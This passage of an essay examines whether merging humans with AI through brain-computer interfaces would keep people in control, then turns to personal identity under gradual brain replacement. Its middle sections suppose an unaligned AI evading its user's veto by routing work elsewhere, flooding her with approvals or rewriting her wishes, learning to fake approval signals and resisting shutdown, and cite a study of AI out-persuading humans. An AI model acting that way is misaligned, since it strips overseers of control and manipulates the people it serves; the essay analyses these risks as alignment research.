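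The analogy is strongest against the hope of winning a race. It is weaker as a general argument against keeping humans involved, because people bought cars to get themselves somewhere. A driver adds nothing to the car's speed, but she chooses the destination, and she can do that with a steering wheel without becoming part of the car.

The roboticist Michael Milford reached a similar conclusion in The Conversation in 2017, in response to Musk's call for people to merge with machines. He expected humans to be useful at first for things the machines couldn't do well, such as making decisions that depend on context. As the machines improved, there would be less reason to include a person. He wrote that technology was outpacing the development of the human brain "by a million to one". He gave no calculation for the figure, but his argument only requires that machines keep improving much faster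 than brains.

Milford also gave a reason to keep the person. He imagined an airport guard with an implant that scans thousands of faces for security risks. Changing an image by less than 1 percent could make an AI of that time mistake a person for a bicycle, and a human might not make the same mistake. A human partner who is worse on average can therefore still be useful if she makes different mistakes. But she must notice when the AI is wrong, which people in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments often failed to do when the AI was better at the task.

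### Goals, judgment and legal authority

The person in a joined system could decide what the work is for, and might not need to do any of the work that the machine does better. Setting a goal takes very little time, so it would barely slow the machine down. For example, a project might take a person working alone a year, or about 2,000 working hours. If she spends one minute giving instructions to a machine that is 1,000 times faster than she is, the pair works about 992 times as fast as she would alone.

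But few people can describe everything they want in one minute. A machine designing a hospital would have to choose between more beds and larger rooms, or between a lower price and an earlier opening. If it stops to ask her 100 questions and she needs ten minutes to answer each, the pair's speed-up falls from 992 to about 107. If it guesses her answers instead, the pair stays fast, but she makes fewer of the decisions.

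Human judgment is also worth the delay wherever it is better than the machine's. That is true of much work today, and it might stay true longest in fields like politics, where Buterin expects people to remain hard to replace. A person may be useful even after the machine is better on average, as the oracle in the chess simulations showed, though it is hard to know when to listen to her. Shoresh and Loewenstein report that some researchers think the human's skill at chess didn't matter at all in unequal chess teams, only her skill at setting up and directing the engine. If that is right, people might keep finding new ways to contribute after the old ones disappear. But choosing and adjusting software is intellectual work too, so a superhuman AI would be better at most of it.

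People can hold legal authority over a decision even if a machine would decide better. A country might, for example, require a judge to decide every criminal case or a doctor to approve every operation. Vaccaro and colleagues note that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, it makes sense to ask only whether a person with an AI does better than a person alone. Today's joined systems do well on that test.

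Such a rule keeps a person in the process without making the process faster or better. It protects her only where everyone has to follow it, so a company or country outside the rule could use the AI alone. Her role could also become a formality. The reviewers at the software company had the authority to reject changes, but as the volume grew, they approved more and more of them without comment.

### Contests a joined system can afford to lose

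A person joined to an AI may not need to keep up with an AI alone in everything. A doctor who uses AI to diagnose a patient correctly has succeeded, even if the AI could have done it faster without her. The same is true of much teaching, research and art, where a good result is still good when someone else's is better. If the most powerful AIs cared about people, as Sutskever hopes, most of life could be like this.

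Some contests also have a level beyond which extra skill makes little difference. Correspondence chess players with good engines draw almost all their games, probably because perfect play by both sides leads to a draw and the engines come close to perfect play. For the same reason, a person with such an engine might draw against a stronger engine. If some kinds of defense work similarly, such as protecting a computer network with very few flaws left to find, a person joined to an AI could be safe even if an AI alone were stronger.

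Other contests have no obvious ceiling. In financial trading, the faster side can take the profit before the slower side acts, and in war it might destroy the slower side's weapons before they are used. A joined system almost as good as its rival could still lose everything. The person could avoid this by letting her AI act alone in such contests and joining it in others. Her side would then be as fast as any other, but she would have no part in the decisions with the highest stakes.

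## Would the human steer the machine, or the machine the human?

A person would probably steer a machine joined to her brain only if its makers had built it to pursue what she wants. A closer connection would not by itself give the machine her goals, and a machine that could write to her brain could also change what she wants. Premise 6 requires, among other things, that her choices direct what the joined system does. Some advocates expect her choices to direct it even when the machine is far more intelligent than she is, because they think every human brain already contains a similar arrangement.

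### Hunger in charge of the cortex

Musk expects a digital layer to relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, according to Tim Urban's 2017 Wait But Why article *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. A hungry person uses her cortex to find a restaurant, compare prices and plan a route, although hunger alone could do none of this. Her wishes might likewise set an AI to work on problems she could never solve herself.

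Musk envisions the AI layer as part of the person rather than an obedient servant: "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." Someone who solved a problem with its help would feel that she had solved it herself, and a disagreement with it would feel like indecision. Urban found this convincing one night but could not explain it to a friend the next day. He kept going back to picturing a separate system he was communicating with.

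Musk wants a fast connection partly because he thinks its speed determines whose side the AI is on. He argues that if the connection is too slow, the AI will go its own way, and that the more separate it is, the more likely it is to turn on people. But a faster connection wouldn't by itself give the human and the AI a common goal, just as a better phone line wouldn't make opposing lawyers want the same verdict.

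Patel suggested a more careful version to Sutskever in their 2025 conversation. The brainstem, he said, drives a person to mate with somebody successful but can't work out what success means in the modern world. The cortex works that out, and the person pursues it. Patel wondered whether this was an example of successful alignment, since emotions that evolved in a very different environment still strongly guide people's actions. If he is right, a simple system can direct a much cleverer one without understanding it.

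Sutskever replied that nobody knows how evolution did this. It's easy to explain why people like certain smells, because smells are chemicals and the genome can connect a smell sensor to the neurons that handle reward. But people also care about their standing in society, and no sensor detects that. Sutskever had considered whether evolution made people care about whatever is active at a fixed location in the cortex. He rejected the idea because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the other half. Byrnes's circuits, which learn to predict the steering part's reactions, are one possible explanation. Until someone confirms an explanation, engineers can't copy the arrangement into a machine.

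### Why the comparison breaks down

The cortex and the older parts of the brain evolved together, so the cortex was never independent of them. An animal whose cortex ignored hunger would have left few descendants. An AI that a company trained separately has no such history with its user's brain.

The cortex also doesn't seem to have rival aims. Sutskever told Patel about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. This is one case, recounted from memory, but it suggests that human intelligence depends on emotion for direction. No separate goals took over when the man lost his emotions, whereas an AI trained to complete tasks could keep working without its user.

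The pseudonymous blogger niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), calls the comparison "leaky" for a similar reason. A misaligned AI would be more intelligent than its user and have different goals, while the limbic system isn't a more intelligent agent with goals different from the cortex's. In Musk's version the cortex is the more intelligent of the two, but it isn't a separate agent either.

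Even inside the brain, the older drives don't always control behavior. People diet, and some take drugs that suppress their appetite. This should worry anyone who hopes to direct an AI the way hunger directs her, because the AI might find a way to suppress her wishes too.

The comparison would work better for hardware with no goals of its own. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, in a 2015 survey quoted in the comments on niplav's essay, thought engineers could in principle extend a brain with a device that used the same basic architecture and merged with it gradually. The user might then keep her original values, whereas connecting her to programs very unlike a brain could give her "cyborg values". The comparison is probably most likely to hold for a brain-like extension, but building one is a different project from connecting people to the AI systems companies are building now.

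### Robert Long's three ways

Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep control of AI even if the analogy fails. Robert Long's *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021) describes three ways they might do so, taken from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg: enhancing people, merging them with AI, and providing brain data for alignment research.

Enhancement would make people better at thinking, including those who try to align AI. niplav suggests that an implant might let someone hold about 11 items in mind instead of seven, look up facts during a conversation, or send a colleague a complicated idea without explaining it. A researcher with such an implant would study an AI much as she does now, only better, and she wouldn't have to connect her brain to it, which avoids many of the dangers of merging.

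Merging would make the AI part of the person. Long quotes Musk's 2016 claim that people could become AI-human symbiotes, and that making this available to anyone who wanted it would solve the problem of control because "we are the AI collectively". Long finds it unclear what this means or what it would look like, and reports that the idea is quite unpopular among people who work on AI safety.

To see how merging might work in practice, niplav considers several designs:

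- **The person supplies the goals.** The AI shows her possible outcomes, reads from her brain how much she likes each one, and works towards the ones she likes best. It would be simpler to read her goals directly, but the brain probably doesn't store ultimate goals separately from habits and plans.
- **The person does some of the thinking.** She might take over long-term planning, where a hidden aim could do the most damage, and leave short-term tasks to the machine. The machine would then have to wait for her plans.
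- **The person can override the machine.** She changes its decisions whenever she dislikes them. An AI with different aims would have a reason to take this power away from her.

Aiding alignment means using recordings of brain activity to train AI. A person might now train a model by choosing the better of two answers, which gives it very little information about why she chose that one. A recording might also show that she found the better answer slightly disgusting, or that she was barely paying attention. Long, who got most of these ideas from conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, also suggests training a model to imitate some of a person's brain activity along with her sentences, so that it might reach those sentences by thinking more the way she does.

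Brain recordings could also help a model infer what people value. A man who orders a salad every day may love salad, or he may hate it and want to lose weight. His brain activity might differ between the two cases even though his behavior is the same.

For all of this, the device only needs to read from the brain, and Long thinks existing devices that don't need surgery might be good enough. Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, works on such devices, which he calls passive brain-computer interfaces. The podcast *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals* presents them as a way for AI to understand much better what people truly value.

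Researchers would first have to learn which signals mean approval, and Long isn't sure that this would work much better than asking people to rate answers from one to ten. A commenter on his post replied that a device might capture many reactions at once, such as how funny, gross or exciting a person finds something, and that few people could report these accurately. Nobody seems to have settled the question by experiment. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 5*, the summary of a 2023 workshop, lists limited access to human data, a shortage of money and a lack of testable hypotheses among the field's problems.

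*Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* (niplav, 2023) raises a more basic objection. It argues that the hard part of alignment is getting an AI to pursue any goal its makers choose, not getting it to understand human values. A con artist may understand what his victim cares about and use that knowledge against her. Brain data would help with alignment only if the AI was already trying to do what people want, or if its makers could use the data to make it try.

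### Faster interaction and the constant gain

The essay by niplav, who is neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher, then collects objections to merging. These are arguments, not experimental results, and niplav mostly assumes an AI that pursues a single goal as far as it can.

According to niplav, most merging proposals would mainly make interaction faster. A person at a keyboard can already rate an AI's answers, inspect its neural network or tell it to stop, and an implant could let her do these things faster. If none of them makes the AI safe, doing them faster probably won't either. Speed could still help in some cases, since a person who followed an AI's reasoning as it happened might notice it starting to hide something that she would miss in a summary afterward. But as the AI improves, its ideas may become harder to translate into human concepts, and a faster connection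 wouldn't solve that.

The benefit of an implant could also be temporary. If it makes someone twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. Suppose an AI has just caught up with her when she gets the implant. The time before it catches up again is:

months gained = d × log₂ g

Here d is the number of months the AI takes to double its capability, and g is how many times more able the implant makes her.

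| One-off gain in human ability | AI doubles every 4 months | AI doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 40 months |
| 100 times | 27 months | 80 months |

This is only an illustration. The doubling time of about four months comes from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and nobody has a scale on which a person or an AI is exactly twice as able as before. Implants could also improve after people get them, but if they doubled people's ability every year and AI's ability doubled every four months, AI's lead would still double every six months.

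Two estimates of how long enhancement would let people keep up with AI differ enormously, and neither is based on measurement. Kurzweil thought in 2001 that connecting brains to computers would keep people level with AI for a couple of decades. The researcher Carl Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, thought the enhancements on offer would keep people level for no more than "a few weeks or months", because research would rapidly improve the AI while human brains stayed much the same.

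Even so, 13 months could be very valuable at the right time. Shulman argues that enhancement has to help mainly by improving early decisions, such as how to align the first AIs that match people across most fields. If enhanced researchers succeeded at that, it would matter much less that later AIs outpaced them. The constant-gain objection is strong against a plan to supervise ever more capable machines forever, but much weaker against using implants to solve alignment once.

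### When the machine wants something else

An unaligned AI would have a reason to remove its human part. Suppose it wants to make as much money as possible, and its user can veto any plan that would hurt people. It could probably earn more without her veto. The same would be true if it wanted to prove theorems or win elections, so niplav expects AIs with a wide range of goals to try to remove their human part.

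The AI could do this without harming her. It might pass the important work to a computer she isn't connected to, or bring her so many decisions that she approves them without looking. It might also change her mind so that she no longer wants to use the veto.

An AI could change a person's mind more easily if it could write to her brain. People have always had to deal with liars and flatterers, and niplav suggests that evolution gave them some defenses against manipulation through speech. But they have never had to deal with signals sent straight to their neurons. Limiting the device to one small region might not help much, because brain regions are connected. Tighter limits would also make the device less useful.

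She might also not notice the change. Wait But Why warns that a hacker could alter someone's thoughts or vote without her knowing, and an AI with the same access could too. Urban and the writer Ramez Naam imagined several levels of access to outside knowledge. At a fairly basic level, an answer appears as text in the user's mind. At a more advanced one, she simply knows it and can't tell whether it came from the internet or her own memory. This is close to what Musk hopes for when he says that the AI would be "you". But she can't give the machine's thoughts extra scrutiny if she can't tell them from her own, so the more completely a merge succeeded on Musk's terms, the harder it would be for her to supervise the machine.

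### Persuasion without an implant

AI can already influence people considerably through ordinary text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI without being told which, then rated it again. The median discussion lasted 14 minutes.

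The strongest human group was made up of elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI moved them another 4.6 points. None of the 275 people who tried to change opinions in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

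The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters with eight hours of coaching. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. Because the researchers limited speed and length together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

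Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations was also no longer detectable in a follow-up about four and a half months after the donation experiment.

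These experiments show that an AI can change people's opinions and choices without any access to their neurons. A device that only reads from the brain would therefore still leave the user open to influence whenever she read the AI's replies. Nobody in the experiments had an implant, so they do not show how much influence an AI could have through one. The researchers also told the AI to persuade people, so the results are not evidence that an AI would try to do so for its own reasons.

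The results also give some reason to doubt that a faster connection would favor the human. If an AI persuades by supplying more information, helping a person take in more of it might make the AI more persuasive as well as more useful. But the participants had to read at their own pace, and an implant might not speed up their understanding.

A bonded AI would also be with its user every day, not for 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it, but they note that messages can be unusually effective within existing relationships. After ten years of good advice, a user might well trust her AI more than she trusts most people.

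### Does merging need an aligned AI first?

These objections suggest that merging can't be the way to align an AI, because a person would need an aligned AI before she could safely merge with it. Shulman, in an earlier comment quoted under niplav's essay, says that creating an aligned AI through a brain interface "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with, and so is superfluous". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people.)

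One reply is to use devices that can read from the brain but not write to it. niplav accepts that this would rule out a direct takeover of the brain, and it would still allow the kinds of alignment aid that Long describes. Researchers could start on it now, with AI systems that are not yet superhuman. This is the strongest argument for using brain interfaces in alignment, although the AI would still learn a lot about its user's psychology and could use that knowledge in what it writes to her.

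Reading also creates problems. If developers reward an AI for producing signals of approval in someone's brain, it may learn to produce the signals without doing anything she would approve of on reflection. More accurate data could also make an AI less likely to accept correction. In some proposed designs, the AI lets a person switch it off because it is unsure what she wants and can learn about that from her decision. A commenter on Long's post pointed out that this stops working if the AI can predict her accurately, since it then learns nothing from her decision.

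A read-only device, the safest kind of interface, would lack much of what advocates mean by merging, since the machine's conclusions would still reach the user through the user's eyes and ears.

Another reply is that alignment may come in degrees. Suppose an AI has roughly the same goals as its user, sometimes misjudges what she wants, and doesn't resist when she corrects it. A faster connection would then help, because she could catch more of its mistakes before they did damage. Shulman's objection is strongest if an AI is either perfectly aligned or hostile, and many AIs could be somewhere in between.

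niplav gives this reply some support, saying that merging could help if the AI were already aligned "or not a maximizer". Sutskever similarly suggested to Patel that the answer may be to build something other than the usual AI that learns by pursuing rewards. People pursue rewards too, he said, but their emotions make them tire of one reward and turn to another. An AI that behaved like this might never pursue any one goal strongly enough to get rid of its user.

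That might not last as AI improves. According to a summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes thinks AIs with different goals won't inevitably seek the same means, such as power, but are likely to if they are sufficiently capable, learn from rewards, and care about outcomes. Partial alignment would then be most dependable in weaker systems, which are also the easiest to control without an implant.

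Musk told Wait But Why that billions of people would have AI extensions and would make decisions about the future collectively. If one person's AI went wrong, everyone else's could help stop it. This is a good argument against letting one company or dictator own the only powerful AI. It is less helpful against misalignment, because a few companies would probably train most of the extensions, and a flaw in one popular model could affect hundreds of millions of people. They would struggle to check each other, since the same flaw might be influencing all of them.

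## Would the joined mind still be the same person?

Bonding saves a person from obsolescence only if she survives the process. Suppose a woman dies during it, and the brilliant mind that comes out has her name, her house and her opinions. That mind might do very well among superhuman AIs, but its success would not benefit her, just as a company's success after its founder's death does not benefit the founder. Premise 6 includes the claim that the person survives. Without that claim, the other five premises don't show that bonding would help her.

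A person who joined her mind to a machine would probably survive if the machine were added to an intact brain and changed her slowly. Her survival is less certain if the machine gradually replaced her brain, though there are good arguments that she would survive that too. It is most doubtful if her brain were copied into a computer. No experiment can settle the matter, because a copy who sincerely believed she was the original would answer every question as the original would.

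### Schneider's warning

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that merging with AI might amount to suicide. *Future Minds* (Schneider, 2008) starts from the idea of an essential property, which a thing cannot lose without ceasing to exist. An espresso machine is still the same machine after the barista turns it off, but not after it melts. If a woman gives up an essential property to become superintelligent, she ceases to exist, and the superintelligent being is someone else. She therefore needs to know which of her properties are essential before she bonds with a machine. Philosophers have given at least four kinds of answer.

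| View | What a person is | Adding a machine to a whole brain | Replacing the brain gradually | Copying the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soul | A nonphysical mind | Survives if the soul stays | Survives if the soul stays | Survives if the soul moves |
| Body | A living brain or body | Survives | Probably dies | Dies |
| Psychological continuity | Memories and character that carry over | Survives if enough carries over | Survives if enough carries over | Disputed |
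| No lasting self | Nothing that persists | Nobody to save | Nobody to save | Nobody to save |

In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called Merge. Over five years, the package enhances all of a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud. The customer is dead by the end if she is her brain, but if she is her memories and character, whether she survives depends on how much Merge changes them.

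Many advocates of merging hold a version of the psychological view that Schneider calls patternism. Kurzweil, for example, compares himself to the pattern water makes rushing past rocks in a stream. The molecules change constantly, but the pattern lasts for years. On this view, a silicon brain with the right pattern would serve as well as a biological one.

Schneider's main objection is that a pattern can be copied. In an excerpt from her 2019 book *Artificial You*, published in Nautilus as *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, she uses an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumor and pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. After the scan, he is still in his old body and still dying. The android has his pattern and thinks it is Jake, but they cannot both be Jake, so having his pattern is not enough to be him. Schneider considers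 adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. This correctly rules out the android, but it also means that the transfer could never have saved Jake.

Jake's case involves copying, but most proposals for bonding don't. In a 2008 paper, Schneider tries to extend the result to gradual change. A patient has 1 percent of her neurons replaced with artificial ones at each visit to the doctor. After the last visit she consists of entirely new matter, like a copy, so Schneider sees reason to conclude that she has become one. Yet after the first visit she is surely still herself, and it would be absurd to pick a percentage at which she stops being herself. Schneider blames patternism for the contradiction.

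The argument's weak step is comparing the patient to a copy. Ordinary bodies also replace most of their matter over the years, and few people think this kills them. The android is an impostor perhaps because it was never connected to Jake's working brain, whereas the patient's new neurons were connected to a working brain.

### Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) uses almost the same case to argue that a person could survive. He imagines tiny devices replacing a person's neurons one at a time, each learning to simulate a neuron before taking over from it. Each device responds to its neighbors exactly as the old neuron did, so the person behaves exactly as she would have without the devices. If she used to say she was conscious, she still does.

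Even so, her consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade away or stay. If it vanished suddenly, a single replacement must have ended it. But surgeons could have divided that replacement into ten smaller ones, and then her consciousness would either fade over the ten or vanish at one of them. If they kept dividing the step at which it vanished, either it would fade or one tiny part of one neuron would make the difference between a full mental life and none. Chalmers finds the second result extremely unlikely.

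If her consciousness faded, she would at some stage have only part of it. She might see in black and white but still praise the colors of a sunset and believe what she said. Chalmers doubts that a person whose mind worked normally could be so wrong about her own experience. He concludes that her consciousness would most plausibly remain throughout.

People can be very wrong about their own experience. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex are blind but insist that they can see. However, these patients walk into furniture, whereas the woman in Chalmers's example would function perfectly, so the comparison only partly undermines his argument.

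Some philosophers raise a more basic objection, which is that consciousness depends on biology. They expect a simulated brain to lack experience, just as a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Chalmers replies that nobody understands how neurons produce consciousness, so there is no good reason to think silicon couldn't. But he assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, which may be false.

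Even if the mind at the end is conscious, it might be someone else's. An identical twin can have a mind just like her sister's without being her sister. Chalmers therefore needs a separate argument about identity. Surgeons replace 1 percent of a man called Dave's brain each month for 100 months:

1. Each month, the man after the operation is the same person as the man before it.
2. If that is true every month, the man at the end is the same person as the man at the start.
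3. Therefore, Dave survives.

Someone who denies the first step has to say that one of the operations killed Dave. Since the surgeons could have worked on one neuron at a time, she may have to say that losing a single neuron can kill, even though people lose neurons all the time. She could instead say that survival comes in degrees, so that Dave survives almost completely each month but hardly at all over the whole 100 months. Chalmers answers that, by the same reasoning, ordinary aging might be a slow death. He relies most on the unbroken stream of consciousness, which he considers an extremely strong reason to say that a person has continued to exist.

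He also predicts that gradual uploading will convince most people once their friends have gone through it and seem unchanged. He is probably right, but this would be poor evidence that the friends had survived, because they would seem unchanged even if uploading had killed them.

### Does the speed matter?

If Dave can survive a replacement that takes 100 months, he can presumably survive one that takes a few hours, and it is hard to say why a few seconds would be different. But an instant replacement looks much like destroying Dave and switching on a copy. Chalmers admits that these arguments conflict. He would happily undergo gradual uploading but would hesitate before instant uploading.

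Keith Wiley and Randal Koene are optimistic that a person would survive having their brain replaced, whether gradually or all at once. They argue that the speed can't matter because there is no particular speed at which the person would start to die. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* gives a reason to think it does matter. If a garage replaces a car's parts one by one over several years, the owner still has the same car. If the mechanics throw out all the parts and build the same model from new ones, she has a new car. Weber's explanation is that a new part needs time to become a working part of the whole.

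Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which each new part might take three days to settle in. If someone replaces one part a day, 97 of the 100 are settled at any time once the process is under way. The number falls to 85 at five a day, 70 at ten a day, and zero if all 100 are replaced at once. When replacement is slow, therefore, parts that already belonged to the object mostly determine what it does next. He thinks that a brain could likewise turn into a silicon brain while remaining the same brain, and that a person may survive as long as her brain does.

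Weber accepts that at some borderline speeds of replacement, nobody could say whether the person had survived. That is uncomfortable, but the same is true of a car whose parts are replaced. I think his account is the best available reason to treat gradual replacement differently from copying.

Chalmers's example does not cover everything that advocates of bonding want, because each new part does exactly what the old one did and Dave ends up no cleverer. Bonding is meant to change how a person thinks, and people with present-day implants have already reported changes of personality. Once the new parts change her thinking, unchanged behavior can no longer serve as evidence that her consciousness is intact. If engineers rebuild her mind one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage, Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that she survives. The main difficulty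 is deciding how much continuity is reasonable. Schneider asks, for example, whether a chip that improves a law student's working memory would already be too sharp a break.

### Parfit: what matters in survival

Derek Parfit, whose book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most of this debate, thought that identity matters less than people suppose. In one thought experiment, surgeons divide a woman's brain and put each half into a new body, and both patients wake up with her memories and character. She can't be identical to both, because they are two people. But if only one transplant had worked, she would have considered herself lucky to survive, and it would be strange if the success of the second meant that she died. Parfit concluded that she should care about her psychological relation to both patients, whether or not either is strictly her.

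The relation consists of things like memories, intentions and character traits that persist over time. It can run through intermediate stages, which helps with an old puzzle of Thomas Reid's that Schneider uses against patternism. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. He grows up to be an officer who remembers the flogging, and then a general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. If memory alone made people the same, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general wouldn't be the boy. Parfit's continuity still links the general to the boy, because each stage overlaps with the next.

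Whether the joined mind would still be the same person may have no answer, but someone considering an implant can at least discuss how many of her memories, projects and attachments it would keep, and whether it would keep them because she had them. Parfit thought direct psychological links mattered as well as overlapping chains of them, and that a person could reasonably care less about a distant future self with whom she had few direct links. Centuries after bonding, the chain might be unbroken even though almost nothing she now cares about was left.

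Many people can't accept that identity doesn't matter. If a doctor told a woman that someone with all her memories would be in agony tomorrow, she would badly want to know whether she would be the one to feel it. The view also raises practical problems, such as who owns the original's house if the original and a copy both have everything that matters.

### Notebooks and the extended mind

Adding hardware to a person might not threaten her identity if minds already include things outside the head. "The Extended Mind", a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argued that they do. In its main example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he takes everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed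 the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. They set these conditions so that not every library would count as part of every reader's mind. They suggested, more tentatively, that Otto must also have consciously accepted the information in the past. Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a tool doesn't become part of someone's thinking merely by being connected to it.

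If Clark and Chalmers are right, people have extended their minds beyond their brains since they learned to write, and an exocortex would continue this. Turner and Schneider agree that an outside record such as a lifelog (a continuous recording of a person's days) can strengthen her psychological continuity, but they are unsure whether it helps her keep the story of her life coherent.

An AI fits the conditions less well than the notebook does. Otto wrote down the address himself, whereas an AI would supply conclusions its user had never considered, so it would fail the tentative fourth condition. The user could meet the third by trusting those conclusions automatically, but then she would also stop checking them. The argument gives better support to the claim that she could survive adding a memory aid than to the claim that everything a machine contributed would be her own thought.

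### An exocortex that takes over

In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola describe an exocortex, a machine that bonds with the brain and that a person might move into without noticing. It connects to the cortex instead of copying neurons one by one, and it learns to work with the cortex much as one region of cortex learns to work with another.

They make three assumptions. The first is that the cortex uses variations of a single method to process all kinds of information, so engineers would not have to work out hundreds of methods. They cite experiments in which surgeons redirected signals from young animals' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and it developed representations of what the animals saw. The second is that regions of the cortex compete to determine what a person pays attention to, so hardware that followed the same rules could join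 the competition. The third is that the brain can already move memories from place to place. They point out that memories form in the hippocampus and later settle in the cortex, and nobody feels them move.

The brain and the exocortex would probably need months or years to adapt to each other's signals. Then, as the brain aged and lost cells, the exocortex would take over more of its functions, until the person existed only there. Recovery from brain injury gives some support to the idea that the person would survive this, since healthy tissue can gradually take over from damaged tissue and the patient's family don't conclude that she has died. But that healthy tissue was part of her from the start, whereas the exocortex would be a manufactured device with its own design.

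An exocortex would also replace only the cortex. Sotala and Valpola call someone whose thinking had mostly moved into one a "partial upload", because many functions would still depend on the rest of her brain. If Byrnes is right that the hypothalamus and brainstem supply people's basic drives, her reasoning might run on computer hardware while her hunger, affection and shame still came from living tissue.

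Two people could also connect their exocortices. The halves of a brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibers, and when surgeons cut these, the result resembles two separate minds. Sotala and Valpola propose the reverse, joining two minds through probably at least millions of connections. An economist joined to a physicist might notice that problems in their fields are similar, even if neither would have thought to mention those problems in conversation.

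If Albert and Bob joined completely, the resulting mind, which Sotala and Valpola call Albob, would remember both lives and might well feel like both men. Both have survived on some versions of the psychological view, but neither has on others, because one person can't be two. Sotala and Valpola think that if people went on to trade memories freely, minds might eventually differ only in their basic preferences. Those who didn't care about losing their identity could also multiply faster than those who did. Most minds in such a world might then not care whether anyone had survived, but that wouldn't reassure a person who cares now.

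### When the brain does a millionth of the thinking

Suppose a woman's exocortex starts out with the same capacity as her brain and doubles every year. After 20 years it has about a million times the capacity of her brain. If both parts run at full capacity, her brain's share of the thinking is:

share = 1 / (1 + m)

Here m is the size of the machine part divided by the size of the biological part. When m is a million, her brain does about one millionth of the thinking, or about 32 seconds of a year's work.

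Her brain is doing as much as it ever did, which is a reason to doubt that she has disappeared. Even in an ordinary brain, a part's share of the computation is also a poor guide to how much of the person depends on it. The cerebellum, which mainly helps to coordinate movement, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. In 2014 doctors in China described a woman in her twenties who had been born without one. She had trouble with balance and speech, but she was still fully a person.

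The source of the system's goals seems more important. If the exocortex works out how to get what her brain wants, she could direct a million times more thinking than she does herself, as a hungry person directs her cortex. But the source of the goals only shows who is in charge, which doesn't settle whether she is still alive. A charitable foundation can pursue its founder's goals for a century after her death. And a woman who loses her religious faith may change most of her goals and still be the same woman.

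Continuity of memory is closer to what people mean by survival, but the numbers are unsettling here too. If she bonded at 40 and the machine part gathered experience a million times as fast as she had, it would take in another 40 years' worth in about 21 minutes. After a day it would have more than 2,700 years' worth, and her life before bonding would make up about 1.4 percent of what the joined mind remembered.

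She might still have every one of those memories. Most adults remember almost nothing from age four and have different tastes now, but their parents don't mourn the child they were, apparently because each stage grew out of the one before. By that standard, the woman survives if the joined mind builds on her memories and changes its aims for reasons she could have followed at the time. Storing her memories would not be enough if its character came from somewhere else.

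Continuity is therefore the better test of whether she survives. Premise 6 requires her to survive and to have some control as a result, and the better test of that control is where the goals come from.

While her brain is alive, someone who thinks she is her brain and someone who thinks she is her memories can agree that she still exists. If it dies in year 20, the first will say that she has died, and the second that she has lost a millionth of her capacity. Bonding may only postpone this disagreement, because Chalmers thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up the biological part entirely in the long run.

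### Agar's case against radical enhancement

A person may have to decide whether to go ahead without knowing which theory is right. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and Chalmers, about 27 percent believed or leaned toward believing that a person survives when a digital emulation replaces her brain, and about 54 percent that she dies.

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that uploading one's mind to a computer would be an irrational risk. He starts from John Searle's claim that a computer cannot really think, however well it imitates thinking. If Searle is right, a woman who uploads herself dies and leaves an imitation behind. If he is wrong, she still gains less than she could have lost, because medicine might by then offer her a long and healthy life in her own body. Agar thinks she should refuse even if she considers Searle probably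 wrong.

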